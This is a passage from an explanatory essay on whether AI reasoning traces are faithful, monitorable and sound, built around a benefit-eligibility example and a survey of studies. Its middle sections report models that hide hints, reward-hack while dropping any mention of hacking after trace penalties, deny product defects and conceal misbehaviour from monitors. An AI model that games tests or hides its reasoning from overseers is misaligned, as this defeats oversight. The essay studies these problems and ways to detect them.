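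The choice of method can also reverse a study's conclusions. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under the Claude judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports the Claude judge's figures. Its rates range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and expert opinions are one of the two types of hint that models acknowledged least. Under the panel method, models acknowledged expert opinions more than any other type.

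An overall rate also depends on the mix of hints, because hint types that change more answers get more weight. If all five types had equal weight, the Claude judge's overall rate would fall from 69.7% to 63.3%.

The score also depends on which text the classifier reads. In the companion study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking traces but only 28.6% of the final answer texts. Young suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answer text is a summary that leaves most things out. Either way, a customer who sees only the final text will learn of the hint much less often than these scores imply.

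Young had no human labels to compare the classifiers with, so his results can't show which is most accurate. He recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of scores.

### Helpful hints, and hints that work through the steps

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested both harmful and helpful hints on 445 logical puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful hints.

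One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address the conflict in writing. A helpful hint causes no conflict, and if it doesn't change the answer, leaving it out of the written reasoning looks harmless. But Cornish and Rogers found that the model rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so the hint did affect how it reasoned.

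This is a problem for the office that handles Ruth's claim, because most caseworkers' notes are presumably right. If the pattern carries over, the model will mention in its traces the notes that clash with the file but leave out the many that agree with it, even where a note has made the model check less carefully. A high faithfulness score on misleading hints would not reveal this.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticise hint tests from the opposite direction in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* As Young summarises their argument, a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a test that looks only for mentions overstates unfaithfulness. The hint may affect the answer by changing the written steps. Suppose a note saying "looks eligible to me" makes the model read an ambiguous payslip generously, so it writes down a lower income and grants the benefit. The written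 figure produced the verdict, but a hint test counts the trace as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the note.

That trace meets Barez and colleagues' requirement of causal dependence but not their requirement of completeness, and a hint test measures only completeness. So the criticism is fair when someone takes a 39% acknowledgement rate to mean that the other 61% of traces are made up. But an auditor would still want to know that the note had influenced the reading of the payslip.

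Chance can also make a model look unfaithful. A hint test treats a change of answer between two runs as evidence that the hint had an influence, but models sometimes change their answers without any hint, even at temperature zero. If 10 of every 100 changes happened by chance, a model that reported every real influence, and nothing else, would score only 90%. With *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filter that makes estimates from such interventions more robust to cases where noise dominates.

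### Copying the last line

Tests that edit the trace have a different problem. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If a researcher corrupts a step in the middle and leaves that line alone, the model can copy the answer from it. Corrupting the end of the solution changes that line. The last steps may then appear to matter most only because they contain the answer.

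Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect on the GSM8K word problems. He gave Qwen 2.5-3B each question with a worked solution and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 97% with the solution intact and did not fall when he corrupted the first or middle third, but corrupting the final third cut it to 21%. He then removed the answer line and kept the steps. Accuracy was 96% with the steps intact and 92% with the final third corrupted, so the drop shrank from 76 points to 4. Garcia calls the two sets of problems matched, although his table gives the first result for 100 problems and the second for 300, a mismatch that could hardly explain so large a difference.

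In a second experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

A correct last line almost completely made up for wrong steps. Garcia concludes that the answer text matters far more than the reasoning, which is clearly true for these models. But when the answer line was wrong, correct steps still raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. An editing test on solutions like these therefore measures the combined effect of the reasoning and the answer's position.

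Garcia proposes three controls for future studies:

- **Ask the question without any solution.** Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% of the GSM8K problems right this way, so it did need the text it was reading. Basu and Chakraborty's study lacked this control.
- **Record where the format states the answer.** On synthetic puzzles whose endings don't restate the answer, the pattern reversed. Phi-3-mini fell from 80% to 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third, and only to 70% when he corrupted the last.
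- **Corrupt every part of the solution in turn**, not only one.

Controls can introduce their own errors. In one control, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers.

The effect may be small in large models. When shown correct steps followed by a wrong final answer, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the correct answer and Mistral-7B gave it 2% of the time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, gave it 39% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B gave it 94% of the time. The two larger models were shown a milder version of the wrong ending, so their size may not explain all of the improvement.

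Among the earlier editing studies, copying could explain Basu and Chakraborty's low necessity scores, but it is less of a problem for Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes and for Jia and Mu's experiments, which left no old answer line to copy. Garcia's main tests also used solutions that the models hadn't written. When he examined models as they wrote, fewer than 5% of answers were fixed early. A model can copy the last line of a finished solution and still need the steps when it writes its own.

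### When training cleans up the trace

A trace can read better while giving the reader less information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

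If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the wording of the traces would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the traces caused the silence.

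An office could make the same mistake on a small scale. If it trained a model to stop writing that a caseworker's note had influenced its answer, that statement would disappear from the traces, but the note might still influence the model's answers.

Leaving the trace out of the penalty does not fully solve the problem, because training on outputs alone can still make traces look safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also write safe-looking reasoning. Second, because the output follows from the trace, safe-looking traces may make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces both. The study also presents two countermeasures, which improved the trade-off between task performance and how much the traces reveal.

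Training doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could make traces more useful to a monitor, a person or program that reads them to detect misbehaviour. The gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard. Allowing longer contexts in training could reduce the gains, even when it improved performance.

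### Why a score expires

A faithfulness score describes one version of a model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studies what changes between versions. Monitorability is how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm. It is a weaker property than faithfulness, because an incomplete trace can still give useful warning.

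The researchers used two indirect measures of how easily a model can be monitored through its trace. The first is how well the model reasons without writing steps, because this ability reduces its need for a trace. It improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better text prediction by the underlying model. The second is how well the model can control what its trace contains, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

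The evidence on how well models control their traces changed within months. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text). By November, it was reporting that reinforcement learning, one kind of post-training, can improve that control. A change can also go unnoticed when there is no test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its traces than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

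Other evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong link, across several models, between lower perplexity and greater ability without written steps. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more serial computation before the model writes anything. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say this model reasons less in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

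An old score can't be corrected for a new version of a model just by lowering it, though. The new version has to be tested, because its score could have moved in either direction. A model that is better at answering without steps should rely less on its trace in editing tests, but acknowledgement of hints can rise from one model to the next. With Claude as the judge, Young scored DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8% for acknowledging hints and the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 89.9%.

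### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should train for informative traces directly. For each prompt x, they sample several traces, each with its own output. A trace c with output a earns the reward

r = (1/|a|) · [log p(a | x, c) − log p̄(a | x)],

where |a| is the length of the output in tokens and p̄ is the average probability of that output over all the traces sampled for the same prompt. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose the output is the single word "due". If its own trace makes it 90% likely and the average is 50%, the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59. If every trace makes it 90% likely, the reward is zero.

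The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose earlier training had damaged their traces. One model had learned to pass visible programming tests without solving the problem, and to hide this from a monitor. Another, built for customer support, had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons.

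| Model | Rate of misbehaviour, before → after | Share of it that the monitor caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

False alarms in the programming case rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter traces. On difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the loss in the model's monitorability rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

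Longer traces don't explain most of these gains. When the researchers rewarded only length in the programming case, the traces became about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks. In the third model, however, rewarding length worked about as well as their method. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also raised the concern that an earlier version of the objective might produce traces that merely repeat the output. Anwar and colleagues removed copied answers from the traces and found that the monitors did almost as well.

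The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe responses, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. But on the safety benchmarks, the traces predicted the outputs better without having any more measured influence on them. Anwar and colleagues did, however, find more influence in the two models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour. They leave open how well the gains would hold up under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

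For decisions like Ruth's, the reward has two gaps. If the model writes only a verdict and reaches the same one whatever its trace contains, every trace earns zero, so training has no reward to increase. The reward also measures how well a trace predicts the output, not whether it states what caused it. In Ruth's case, the correct derivation predicts the verdict "due" very well and could earn the full reward without mentioning the caseworker's note.

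## When is a plausible argument a correct one?

A trace can disclose everything that led to an answer and still contain a bad argument, which can read as smoothly as a good one. Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. (Barez and colleagues used "soundness" more broadly, to mean meeting whatever standard governs the task.) The conclusion of a sound argument is therefore always true, though an unsound argument can also reach a true conclusion.

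Here are three traces about the benefit, which is due to residents with an income below 20,000 who are either disabled or at least 65:

- *Every disabled resident gets the benefit. Omar is a disabled resident. Due.* This is valid, but the first premise is false. The verdict is wrong, because Omar's income is 45,000.
- *Every resident over 65 gets the benefit. Ruth is a resident and is 67. Due.* This is also valid with a false first premise, but the verdict is correct.
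- *Ruth is a resident, and 18,500 is below 20,000. Due.* Both premises are true and the verdict is correct, but the argument is invalid. The same premises would be true of a healthy 40-year-old with Ruth's income, who isn't entitled to anything.

An auditor who compares only verdicts will pass both traces about Ruth, even though the reasoning in one would also make a 67-year-old millionaire eligible for the benefit. The trace about Omar will pass if the auditor checks only whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

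### A fluent trace with the wrong number

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. A woman picked at random tests positive, and someone asks a model how likely she is to have the condition. It might write:

*The test detects 90% of people who have the condition and wrongly flags only 9% of those who don't. Since she tested positive, the probability that she has it is about 90%.*

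Both figures match the question, and the text reads well. But 90% is the chance that a sick person tests positive, and the question was how likely a person who tests positive is to be sick. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 test positive too. So only 90 of the 981 people with a positive result are sick, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

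P(sick | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092.

The fluent trace never uses the 1%. Its answer would be right only if about 47% of people had the condition.

Faithfulness doesn't establish that the argument is correct, because the trace may accurately report the model's mistake. Another model might recall "about 9%" from a textbook example and then write out the calculation above. That trace would be unfaithful, but its argument would be sound and anyone could check it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will handle the next case.

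Coherent answers aren't necessarily correct either. A model that misreads 1% as 10% will calculate a 53% chance that the woman is sick and a 47% chance that she is healthy. These answers are consistent with each other, and the model applies the theorem correctly, but both are wrong because it started with the wrong number.

### Correct by which standard?

The 9% answer is correct under probability theory, given the numbers in the question. Calling an answer "normatively correct" always requires naming a standard like this, and some standards determine the answer more fully than others.

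| Standard | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether a conclusion follows from given premises | Whether the premises are true, and how to translate ordinary language into them |
| Probability theory | How likely something is, given a starting probability and the reliability of the evidence | The starting probability |
| Expected utility | Which option is best, given the probabilities and the value of each outcome | How much each outcome is worth |
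| Legal rules | The verdict in cases that the text clearly covers | Vague terms, conflicting rules and unforeseen cases |
| Ethics | Cases on which the main moral theories agree | Which theory to apply when they disagree |

Competent people can disagree about anything in the last column. Suppose a doctor tests only patients with symptoms, 20% of whom have the condition. If the test is as reliable for them as for everyone else, a patient who tests positive has a 71% chance of being sick. Two doctors who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about which group a patient belongs to.

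They can also agree on the 9% and disagree about what to do. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick person and C the harm of treating a healthy one. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, treatment is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or B/C > (1 − p)/p.

At p = 90/981, the right-hand side is 9.9. A patient who thinks the benefit is 20 times as large as the harm should choose treatment, and one who thinks it is 5 times as large should refuse. Expected utility theory gives each patient a definite answer but doesn't determine which ratio is right.

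Ruth's case has one correct answer under the benefit rule. If she spent five months of every year abroad, two tribunals might disagree about whether she was a resident, and a higher court might have to decide. No equivalent court decides ethical questions. If the office can make only one home visit, some ethicists would send it to whoever benefits most, while others would hold a lottery to give every applicant an equal chance. A trace can contain a good argument for either choice, and no calculation will show that either is wrong.

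### Scoring models for rationality

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, combined many standards of rationality in one benchmark. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2022–2024, with questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory. They converted most results to scores from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational) and compared them with published results for people.

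On the cognitive science tests, people averaged 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.68. Among the reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 and DeepSeek R1 0.75, but DeepSeek V3, which isn't a reasoning model, did best with 0.79.

Some of these tests have clear right answers. In one, a police officer has to enforce the rule that beer drinkers must be over 18. Each of four cards has a person's age on one side and their drink on the other, and the visible sides read "drinking beer", "drinking coke", "22 years of age" and "16 years of age". The officer needs to turn over "drinking beer" and "16 years of age". People scored 0.44 on problems of this kind and 0.19 on abstract versions with the same logic. GPT-4o also did better with familiar rules, scoring 1.00 on them and 0.33 on the abstract versions. o1 and R1 scored 1.00 on both types, though each type had only three questions.

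The benchmark also includes a base-rate problem about a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John, a participant picked at random, is 34, has a nice house in a fancy neighborhood, and invests a lot of time in his career. He is more likely to be a nurse than a doctor, unless this description fits doctors at least 199 times as often as nurses. The stronger models were less prone than people to most of the decision-making biases tested. One exception was a different kind of base-rate problem, in which the base rate carries causal information.

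Models might have memorised famous puzzles like these, so Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three of the tests. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions, and no model's score changed by more than 0.12. This is reasonable evidence that the models weren't just repeating stored answers, although a model could have memorised a method and applied it to the new numbers.

The choice of norms is harder to defend in other parts of the benchmark:

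- **Risk.** A model gets a higher score for taking fewer risks. But as the axiom tests showed, a cautious agent and a bold one can both be coherent. The benchmark also rewards low loss aversion, which it tests with a 50% chance to win $80 and a 50% chance to lose $50. A model therefore scores better for accepting that gamble and for avoiding risks elsewhere.
- **Cooperation.** In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 40 points each, and two who both defect get 25 each. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more, so the benchmark counts defection as rational. In an indefinitely repeated version, it rewards cooperation. Game theorists can justify both rules, but a model that cooperates in the one-shot game out of concern for the other player gets the same score as one that doesn't understand the game.
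- **Self-description.** Several psychology scores come from statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings". These record how a model describes itself, which is weak evidence of how it reasons.

Most models scored below people in game theory, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that games are too complex for them, but some models may have scored low because they preferred to cooperate. An overall rationality score combines mistakes in logic with disagreements about values, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. An office that wants a model to apply a benefit rule would learn more from the model's result on the police officer problem than from its overall score.

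### Steering a model towards a wrong answer

Each of the two valid traces at the start of this section supports its verdict with a false premise, while the third has true premises that don't support its verdict. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) changed a model's answer by intervening on its internals and found both faults in the arguments it then wrote.

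The study tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes/no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. The researchers recorded each model's internal activations just before it began its reasoning trace. They averaged these separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in the model's activations. How far a new question's activations pointed in that direction predicted the model's final answer well.

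The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. Every model had an AUC above 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour, but the range on logic was 0.69 to 0.88. Written steps also helped most on logic overall, so the models probably worked out more of those answers while writing.

Next, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of this direction to its activations while it wrote, pushing it towards the wrong answer. This changed the answer more often than pushing equally hard in a random direction. GPT-5-mini then judged the traces that ended in the wrong answer. It assessed whether they contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. A random sample of 200 gave these results:

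| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

The 47 traces whose only error is a false premise are valid but unsound. One model, pushed to accept a sentence about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player, and its conclusion followed. A reader who knew nothing about sport would find no fault in the argument. The 40 traces with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow are easier to catch. In one, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

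The five apparently sound traces must be classification errors, since every trace in the sample ended in a wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 traces again, 81.5% got the same label.

This is good evidence that a small model can argue for an answer that something else has pushed it towards. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Traces with both faults became more common with stronger steering, so many of the 108 probably came from a model that the steering had damaged. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have changed that answer directly. The method had almost no effect on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and the researchers suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write.

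### Fluent steps on unfamiliar problems

A model can also write convincing steps without being able to carry them out correctly. To study this, Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025). The models learned two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

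On combinations from the training data, the whole response was correct 100% of the time. On new combinations of the same operations, this fell to 0.01%. The steps and answers failed separately:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination except shift, then shift | Shift, then shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only rotate, then shift | Shift, then rotate | 0% | 100% |

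In the first case, the models had only seen an initial shift followed by a rotation, and they seem to have repeated that pattern. In the second, they apparently kept to the familiar order. A shift and a rotation give the same result in either order (CCYRN for APPLE), so the answer was right even though the steps were wrong.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, the range of problems that the training data covers. They also prove that the error on new problems is at most the training error plus terms that include the difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the new problems. This upper limit does not rule out poor performance on unfamiliar problems, but it does not show that a model will perform poorly on them either.

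Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small for us to learn much about reasoning models from it. He also argues that the task is computation, because it never requires a choice between approaches, and that the researchers didn't compare the models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields. The revised study partly addresses the first objection, but not the other two. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and two existing models of 8 and 14 billion, fine-tuned on the letter tasks, which showed similar trends.

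More recent experiments had much better results on unfamiliar combinations. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on chains of three and five operations and tested it on chains of nine. The model got 90.4% right with written steps and 5.7% without. When they left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so that the model saw it only by itself, accuracy on chains of nine was still 67–87%, depending on the operation.

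The model's accuracy depended on what it wrote in each step. Its traces listed the current string and the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed some of this information, average accuracy on chains of seven fell from 85% to 68%. After training on single operations alone, the model solved only 22% of the nine-step problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also reports that models trained on examples that needed at most four steps could handle ones that needed up to eleven.

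So models can combine familiar steps in new ways, but whether they do depends on the training data and on what the trace records. Variety in that data may explain much of the disagreement, since the Arizona State models saw at most three combinations in the tests above. Even a model that generalises well makes more errors on longer chains. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a nine-step chain is entirely right only 91% of the time, and the chains with errors may read just as well.

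Good results don't prove that the steps are good arguments. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models could improve at reasoning tasks by training on a stronger model's reasoning traces, even when every trace led to a wrong answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group found that models trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

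Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some of the best-known negative results, from researchers at Apple, came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only copy familiar patterns. But this success doesn't show whether the trace was faithful, because mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line without knowing how the model found it.

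### What fluent explanations do to readers

Most people who receive a model's answer can't check it that thoroughly. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 participants difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

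Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain because the contradictions arose naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those 3 may have differed from the other 9 in other ways.

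Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared different kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

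The table shows how often participants accepted R1's answers. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the study.

| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
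| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. People who saw the full trace made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%), compared with 41.9% for the full trace and 40.9% for arguments on both sides.

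The trace mainly led people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to reject more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might when an office refuses someone a benefit, the two-sided arguments look better.

But each acceptance rate rests on fewer than 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The rise in accepted right answers from 61% to 76% is just above that threshold, but none of the differences in accepted wrong answers are, including the one between one-sided and two-sided arguments.

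The best explanation also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Traces and their summaries helped most when participants were familiar with the problem, and two-sided arguments helped most when participants didn't think they could solve it. So a caseworker who knows the benefit rule well might get more from the full trace than a new colleague would. Participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the model reached its answer.

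## Can fixed rules decide while the model only reads the case?

An office can use a short program instead of a language model to apply the benefit rule. The program applies the rule the same way every time, but it can't read a letter. Hybrid systems therefore use a language model to turn the text of a case into facts or code. A deterministic component, which always returns the same output for the same input, then computes the decision.

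Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules. Three of them cover most of the designs below:

- **Model as Sensor.** The model reads a document and reports facts. Rules determine which facts to accept and what follows from them.
- **Model as Author.** The model drafts the rules. A checker tests the draft against known cases, and a person decides whether to adopt it.
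- **Model as Translator.** The model turns a person's question into a request that the rules can answer, and then puts the answer into words.

In all thirteen, fixed rules control the decision, and no model-written code runs until it has been checked. Much of the research is less strict. In many experiments, the model writes a new program for each case and an interpreter runs it immediately. In others, the model decides when to call the rules.

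### Ruth's case in a rule engine

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, set out the first design. An expert writes down what to look for in a case and the rule that decides it. The system then takes three steps:

1. The model picks out the things that the rule mentions, such as a person or a statement.
2. The model judges which of the listed properties each of them has, and gives a reason.
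3. A solver applies the rule to those judgements.

One test of this approach used hearsay, which in American courts is a statement made outside the court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. In one case, the question was whether Martin had punched James, and the evidence was that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer asked him. The model identified the nod as a statement and "Martin punched James" as its content. It then had to judge whether the statement was made out of court and what it was meant to prove, and the solver combined the answers.

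For the benefit, the model has to find four facts. From Ruth's file, it might extract this record:

| Fact | Value | Passage in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Yes | "has lived in the city since 1998" |
| Income | 18,500 | "yearly pension of 18,500" |
| Age | 67 | "67 years old" |
| Disabled | No | "reports no disability" |

The rule engine puts these values into the rule:

due = yes AND (18,500 < 20,000) AND (67 ≥ 65 OR no) = yes.

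The rule doesn't take the caseworker's note as an input, so the note can't affect this step. It could still affect how the model reads an ambiguous payslip, but that reading produces a single number, which an auditor can compare with the payslip.

In Handschuh and colleagues' version, ordinary software checks whether each quote in the last column appears word for word in the source. This catches invented passages, but a real passage can still be paired with a wrong value. For example, if the file gives Ruth's pension after tax and the rule means income before tax, the quote still passes. The check can also reject correct values, as it did with a small model of 8 billion parameters. In that test, the hybrid got 45% right, while the model alone got 60%.

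The system also has to handle missing facts. If Ruth's file doesn't mention where she lives, a simple engine can't confirm the residence condition and returns the same result as if she lived abroad. Handschuh and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from "no", so the office can ask Ruth for proof of address instead of refusing her. They also record a failed model call, a garbled reply and an unclear judgement as three further outcomes.

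### When a wrong fact changes the decision

Suppose the model extracts each of the four facts correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89.

So about one record in nine contains an error. Many of these errors don't change the decision. If the model wrongly records Ruth as disabled, she still qualifies by age. Reading her income as 15,800 also makes no difference, but reading it as 81,500 makes her lose the benefit.

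To see how often the verdict is right, suppose every error is large enough to turn a condition from met to unmet, or the reverse. Ruth's verdict is right if the model gets her residence and income right and doesn't lose the age-or-disability condition. It loses that condition only if it gets her age wrong and her disability right:

P(Ruth's verdict is right) = 0.97 × 0.97 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.914.

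Omar, who is 40 and disabled, isn't entitled to the benefit because his income is too high. He gets it wrongly only if the model misreads his income and the other conditions still come out as met:

P(Omar's verdict is right) = 1 − 0.03 × 0.97 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.03) ≈ 0.972.

Ruth therefore gets a wrong refusal 8.6% of the time and Omar gets a wrong grant 2.8% of the time, even though the model reads both cases with the same accuracy. Ruth has to meet every part of the rule, so there are more ways for an error to hurt her. An office can't tell how often it will turn away people who qualify if it knows only how often its model extracts facts correctly.

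Two errors in a record can also cancel out. If the model misses Ruth's age and wrongly marks her as disabled, the verdict is right but the stated reason is wrong. Errors are also rarely independent. One bad scan can spoil several facts in a record. A model that always mistakes net income for gross income will repeat the error in every record.

Missing one figure can reverse a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) used a model and a solver to check the reasons agencies gave for decisions about CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. The system did not decide eligibility. In one real case, a person living alone had $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, which together exceeded the limit of $2,082. If a system that did decide eligibility missed the wages, it would count only the benefits,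 which are below the limit, and reach the opposite result.

### What the rule engine adds

In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested the first design on eleven models and three tasks, with 94 test cases per task. The models had to identify hearsay, decide whether a scientific abstract described using a method for a particular purpose, and judge whether a statement about who could join a clinical trial followed from the trial's criteria.

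The researchers compared four approaches. In the first, they gave the model a few solved examples and asked for an answer. In the second, they asked it to reason step by step. In the third, the model extracted facts for a rule engine, which drew the conclusion. In the fourth, the model extracted facts in the same way but drew the conclusion itself. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and *recall* (the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds).

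| Task | Solved examples | Step by step | Extraction, engine decides | Extraction, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
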